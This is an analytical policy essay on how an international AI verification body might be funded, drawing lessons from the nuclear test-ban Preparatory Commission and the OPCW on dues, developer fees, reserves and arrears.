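To get a better answer, researchers would first need the amount and date of every state's payment to each body over at least ten or fifteen years. They could then compare how the same government paid the Commission and the IAEA in the same year, which would remove the effect of a recession or a change of president. The IAEA already reports the status of contributions in its yearly accounts and each September, as in *Situation des contributions financières à l'AIEA* (2025). The Commission would have to start publishing amounts too.

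The most useful test would compare payments to the same organisation before and after its treaty took effect. The OPCW had a preparatory commission, funded by the states that had signed its treaty, from 1993 until the treaty took effect in 1997. If the same governments paid noticeably faster after 1997, that would be good evidence that a treaty's legal force improves payment, especially if their payments to other international bodies did not also improve.

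## How could an AI verification body be funded before a treaty binds states?

Governments could start by funding the body through research grants and gifts for particular projects, as they already do for much of today's AI safety work. Compulsory dues like the Preparatory Commission's would need an agreement between states, and governments have not yet written one that limits AI. If they did, they would have to decide how much the United States should pay, since it has most of the world's AI computing power, and how much should come from the private companies that own the chips.

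### How existing proposals treat money

AI verification researchers have mostly written about the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, but takes no stance on whether this would need an international institution. It recommends spending on research and on "bug bounties", rewards for finding flaws in a system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) covers only verification and self-reporting, and assumes "substantial political will", which leaves little reason to ask what happens when a member doesn't pay.

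The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task). Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. Under Article III, the members of an Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale that the Council sets. The institute's *Summary* (2026) also proposes a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later.

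Other states could therefore join without paying, which would make it easy for them to sign. But the body would depend entirely on two rivals for its funding. The Council needs consensus for every decision, including the budget, so a disagreement between the two governments about their shares could leave the body with no budget. The funding clause provides neither a reserve nor a penalty for late payment.

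For the years before such a treaty, Scher and colleagues want governments to fund pilot projects that use satellite images or public information, then build prototypes of verification equipment, and then have the United States and China test methods of checking how each other's chips are used. They give no sums for this work and no formula for sharing the cost, and they include dues only in the agreement itself.

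Two proposals from August 2026 rely on national budgets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up verification technology so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute to set up a verification team and give grants to outside groups. He suggests that a £10 million project (about $13 million) would immediately put Britain in the lead.

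### Who pays for today's AI bodies

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but some of its programmes also receive outside money. One is the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the project's funding at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI and contributions from Microsoft and others.

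Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, has promised to support British academic laboratories in kind, with computing time worth $50 million a year for five years (The News International, *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*, 2026). The British government announced £600 million of AI funding the same month (Dunya News, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026). That sum covers biosecurity, cyber defence and research, so it is not a measure of the institute's own budget.

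The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, so it depends on Congress for money. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. A company that stopped cooperating would not owe it anything.

International AI bodies have even less independent income. The British institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence by outside experts, so the report relies heavily on one government. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no dues-paying members, so its money has to come from donors or the UN's strained budget.

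The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 does not appear to carry any funding. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* describes two commitments: regular talks about risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using it. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The next talks were due in Shenzhen later that month, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

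In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that a US-China channel for AI incidents would probably need technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Each government would then pay its own staff, so neither could fall into arrears with the other.

Very little of this money goes to verification. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million (about $20 million) on technical research into AI verification for international agreements, and that only about 15 engineers work on it full time. He acknowledges that Amodo, the British company he runs, would benefit from more spending, so his figures are a rough guide. But even if the true total were several times higher, it would be small compared with the Commission's $139 million a year.

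### Dues that begin with a signature

The proposals are little help in judging whether the Commission's funding rules would suit an AI verification body, so the conditions for copying those rules are mostly inferred from the Commission's record.

States could fund an AI verification body through dues that start at signature only if they had an agreement to sign, but the agreement wouldn't have to contain the final limits. It could be a short text, like the Commission's founding resolution, that creates a preparatory body for AI, gives it a programme of research and testing, and divides the cost among states.

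Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common goal, but that rules about the computations in data centres would take several years of serious work to verify. They don't apply this to a preparatory body, but it seems to follow that states could safely agree on funding before they agree on limits.

The agreement would also have to specify what the money is for. The test-ban negotiators gave the Commission a list of stations to build, and nobody has an equivalent list for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than 20 possible verification mechanisms and several unsolved research problems. Without an agreed programme, members could spend every budget session arguing about which mechanisms to try.

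A modest first programme might be enough. Harack and colleagues think a "crash program" could make a small number of important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that more robust systems covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. A preparatory body could start with one or two test sites and build the larger network once its members knew what worked.

The most important condition is that the states with the chips sign. India has stayed out of the test-ban treaty, yet the Commission can detect an Indian test from stations in other countries. An AI verification body could learn something about an American or Chinese data centre from satellite images and electricity use, but Harack and colleagues conclude that states need each other's cooperation to verify what the chips inside are computing. If the United States or China stayed out, the other members would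 pay for a system that couldn't inspect much of what it was meant to check.

### Income or computing power?

An AI body could use the existing UN scale to divide its costs if most states joined and accepted that contributions should depend more on ability to pay than on who has the technology. For AI, these two measures would assign states very different shares.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their data and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the total. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers and went up to early 2025, so the true shares could be quite different now.

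The table splits a budget of $139.3 million, the Commission's headline figure, in three ways. The amount is an illustration, not an estimate of what AI verification would cost. The first split assumes that all UN members join, so the rates need no adjustment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would pay the fee in proportion to their capital spending.

| Who pays | UN scale | Share of AI computing power | Fee on four companies |
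|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $30.6 million (22%) | $104.5 million (75%) | $139.3 million (100%), paid by the companies |
| China | $27.9 million (20%) | $20.9 million (15%) | Nothing |
| All other states | $80.8 million (58%) | $13.9 million (10%) | Nothing |

Basing contributions on computing power instead of income would more than triple the American bill and reduce China's by a quarter. Congress would probably object to paying five times as much as China for a body meant to restrain both countries. Other governments might reply that the United States gets most of the economic benefit from AI and creates most of the need for inspections. A similar argument supports charging states that possess chemical weapons.

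If only the United States and China took part, as in the first stage of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the UN scale would split the cost fairly evenly. The United States would pay 52%, or $73.0 million a year, and China would pay $66.3 million. If contributions were based on computing power instead, the American share would be 83%, or $116.1 million. The choice of scale would shift $43 million a year between the two governments, and either could veto it. An equal split might be easier to agree on than either formula.

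Charging by computing power would also give states a reason to hide it. A verification body needs accurate declarations of where chips are, and under this formula governments that declared more chips would pay more. For the United States, each percentage point would be worth $1.4 million a year. That is trivial compared with the value of the chips, so money alone would rarely make a government lie, but the incentive would be unhelpful in a system that depends on trust. Members could reduce it by charging in broad bands, or by using outside estimates based on chip sales and electricity use.

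The UN scale doesn't have this problem, so it is probably the better starting point for a preparatory body with many members. Members could add a surcharge for computing power once they had a reliable register of chips.

### Charging the developers

The four companies planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The illustrative budget is 0.019% of that. At that rate, a company with a capital budget of $200 billion would pay $38 million a year, more than the United States would owe under the UN scale.

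The comparison shows that the industry could easily afford such a fee, but $139 million may not be enough, because the cost of verification depends on what inspectors have to do, and much of the companies' spending goes on things other than AI chips.

A fee on developers would be easier to enforce than dues from states, because a government can take a company to court if it doesn't pay, which the Commission can't do to a state. A national law could also impose the fee before any treaty took effect.

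But a country has to pass that law, and if only the United States did, the whole budget would come from there and Chinese companies would pay nothing. Fist and colleagues argue that AI policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries. At 0.019% of capital spending, the disadvantage would be tiny, but the companies would still have a good argument that the fee was unfair. If China charged its own companies at the same rate, each country's share of the budget would probably be closer to its share of computing power.

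Capital spending is also an imperfect basis for the fee. A developer that rents computing power from a data-centre owner would not pay directly, and Amazon would pay for its warehouses as well as its chips. A fee on registered chips would be fairer, and Scher and colleagues' draft would provide the necessary register. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used for AI. They expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day and the smallest covered clusters only in the second year, so a fee could begin with the largest owners.

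If companies paid their fees to their own government to pass on to the verification body, the government could withhold the money, as the United States has apparently withheld its dues to the Commission. Companies could instead pay the body directly under national law, but then a small international organisation would have to bill some of the world's most powerful firms. An independent account that released the money automatically each quarter might be a reasonable compromise.

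### What could replace the loss of a vote?

Suspending a debtor's vote would hardly work in a body run by two governments that must agree on everything. If the Council that Scher and colleagues propose suspended the American vote, China could run the organisation alone. The United States would presumably leave before accepting that, as would China if its own vote were suspended.

In a larger organisation, the penalty could have some effect on smaller states, especially if members elected the director or chose laboratory sites. It would still be a weak threat against the United States, as the Commission has found. The members would therefore need to be able to withhold something that large payers would miss more.

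An AI body could penalize a state that owed money by excluding it from joint experiments or withholding its share of the research. But it should probably let the state keep access to evidence about compliance, such as inspection results, as the Commission does with its monitoring data. Without that evidence, the state would have no good reason to believe that other states were keeping to the rules. The penalty should probably be limited to the loss of things like contracts, staff posts and early access to technology.

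Companies would be easier to pressure into paying once an agreement was in force. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, larger training runs need approval from inspectors, and a body could refuse to process an application until the company had paid. This would be a strong incentive, but a preparatory body couldn't use it because companies wouldn't need approval until the treaty's restrictions took effect.

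### Gifts for experiments

Gifts tied to a specific purpose are the easiest part of the Commission's arrangement to copy, because they don't need a treaty or a common scale for dividing costs among states. A government could pay for a test data centre, lend engineers or provide chips. Several kinds of AI research already receive money this way, as does the British Alignment Project.

Nuclear verification began with national research too. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points to Project Vela, a US government research programme on detecting nuclear tests, as a model. Milton also cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested methods together, and mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990. If similar work were done for AI, each government could pay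 for its own equipment and staff, so no dues would be needed.

Some of this work has already begun on a small scale. Amodo is building a pilot system that copies the network traffic from a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computations, to check that the chips did what their operator claims. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Publishing failures matters because a donor with a product to sell might prefer to hear only about successes.

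Gifts work well only if someone else pays for the basic organisation, as the OPCW's crisis showed. An AI body could require every gift to include a percentage for salaries, security and maintenance. Donors dislike such charges, but without them a few large gifts could leave the body with equipment it couldn't afford to run.

The donor should not control the evidence either. Nvidia's gift is useful for general safety research but would be awkward for a body that had to inspect Nvidia's chips. Harack and colleagues ask whether chip companies such as Nvidia could prove that their designs follow agreed rules without revealing trade secrets. An inspector investigating that question should not get most of its computing power from the same company.

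### A fixed budget for a changing technology

A frozen budget has been hard for the Commission, even though it knows what it has to maintain. It would probably be harder for an AI verification body, because AI verification is much less settled and its costs could rise or fall quickly.

Costs would rise if developers learned to train large models across many small data centres, because inspectors would have to cover far more sites. Harack and colleagues plan for this possibility. Growth in the number of monitored chips could also strain the budget. If that number grew by 40% a year and the budget stayed the same, the body would have about half as much money per chip after two years.

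Some tasks would also be far too expensive for a budget of this size. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips from owners who don't have a monitored place to keep them. They put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the whole $139.3 million budget would buy fewer than 4,500 chips, less than half of what they count as one large data centre. National governments would have to buy the chips, and a common budget could pay only for inspecting them afterwards.

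On the other hand, costs per chip could fall sharply once the technology existed. Harack and colleagues argue that a system for checking computations would be hard to build but could then check a great many. They also suggest that putting more chips in large, neutral data centres would leave fewer sites to monitor. Nobody can tell yet which effect would be larger.

An AI verification body could pay for salaries and offices from a fixed budget, and for equipment from a separate fund whose size members review every year. The equipment fund could grow with the number of chips being monitored. Finance ministries would want a ceiling on it, since their bills could otherwise become very large as the AI industry grows.

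### Protecting the body from a large default

The reserve an AI body would need depends on how much its largest payer contributes. To cover one year without US contributions, the illustrative body would need $30.6 million under the UN scale, or less than three months of its budget. If it set contributions by computing power, it would need $104.5 million, or nine months. Either reserve would be a much larger share of the annual budget than the one the OPCW used up in 2026.

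Advance payment would offer better protection. If the United States paid three years of dues on the UN scale at once, the body would have $92 million before the work began. A later American government could still refuse the next payment, but the staff would have time to reduce costs or find other donors. The body would need to receive the money upfront, because a promise to pay later is no safer than ordinary dues. Nvidia's five-year pledge of computing time, for instance, is valuable, but the company still has to deliver it each year.

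Governments may not want to pay in advance, because a country that has already paid can't threaten to withhold its contribution. The US Congress also normally approves money a year at a time. Other members could offer a small discount for early payment, or promise to return unspent money if the project ended.

If the advance were large enough, the body could cover its budget from investment income. An endowment of about $3.5 billion would provide $139 million a year if it earned 4% after inflation. States are unlikely to provide that much, because it is more than 20 years of the budget. For the four companies, it would be a single payment equal to about 0.5% of their planned capital spending in 2026. The body would no longer depend on annual contributions, but its members would lose one of the few ways they could force it to improve.

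Capping each payer's share limits the damage if one defaults, but it shifts costs to the other payers. Suppose the body charged member states in proportion to their computing power and applied the UN's 22% ceiling. The United States and China would both reach the ceiling, and the other states would pay 56% of the budget despite having only about 10% of the computing power. The result would be almost the same as the UN scale. A cap also works only if there are enough payers, since four companies limited to 20% each could cover only 80% of the budget.

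Income from several sources may be safer than a strict cap. For example, states could pay half of the budget on the UN scale and companies could pay the other half in fees. The American government would then owe 11% of the total, or $15.3 million, and its default would be painful but manageable. Splitting the budget this way would help only if the fees were independent of the government. If the government could also stop American companies from paying, the body might lose more than half of its income.

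Company money brings its own danger, which economists and lawyers call "capture": a regulator starts to serve the businesses it is meant to control. The risk is greatest when companies choose whether to give, how much, and for what. A compulsory fee would reduce it if:

- a published formula set each company's payment
- the money went into the general budget, with no conditions attached
- companies had no say over inspectors, budgets or the choice of sites
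- staff had to wait before taking a job with a company they had inspected

These rules wouldn't remove the industry's influence. AI companies employ most of the people who understand the systems, and a verification body would want to hire them and ask for their help. Milton sees this movement of staff as a benefit and notes that the British institute has recruited from American developers. That is probably true for a research institute, but an inspectorate would have to be stricter about whom it hired, even if that made hiring harder.

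### What if no treaty comes?

An AI body could wait as long for its treaty as the Commission has. Its staff would have an incentive to say that success was close, and members might find it easier to renew a small budget than to admit that the talks had failed. Governments could also use their contributions as an excuse for not agreeing to limits.

An end date would reduce this risk. Members could fund the body for five years and require a new decision to continue, instead of having to pay until a treaty takes effect. They could also make each stage of funding depend on a result, such as a test in which American and Chinese engineers both accept the evidence. But a short term makes it harder to recruit good staff, and political interest could return just after the body had closed. Keeping its designs and test results public would preserve at least part of the investment.

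The work might also be useful without a treaty. According to Harack and colleagues, the same infrastructure could help companies prove that they follow national or European law. Milton adds that customers could check whether they were getting the AI model they had paid for. Both benefits are plausible, but neither has brought in much income so far. Fist and colleagues sensibly suggest that spending of this kind should either cost little or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear. A few million dollars for experiments would pass that test more easily than $139 million a year.

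That larger sum would be hard to spend well at first. It is about seven times Milton's upper estimate of all spending on the field to date, and a new organisation couldn't hire hundreds of experienced engineers when only about 15 do this work full time. Starting with perhaps $10 million to $20 million a year would give the field time to grow. This range is a judgment based on Milton's figures, not a costed plan.

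An agreement between only the United States and China might not need a common verification body. Each side could pay its own inspectors instead, which would avoid arrears, assessment scales and disputes over votes. Scher and colleagues note that the main nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow left verification to the two parties. Harack and colleagues think institutions become particularly valuable when three or more states need complicated procedures to cooperate.

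Even two states might have to share some costs. Several of the schemes that Harack and colleagues describe need a neutral data centre, where both sides can check sensitive information without handing it over. Neither government would trust the other to own it, so they would have to pay for it jointly or let a third country pay. A neutral state that wanted a role in AI diplomacy could offer to build one as a large tied gift, which wouldn't require a treaty.

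VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most Washington and Beijing can manage. If he is right, the two countries are more likely to fund their own institutes and exchange test methods than to contribute to a common budget.
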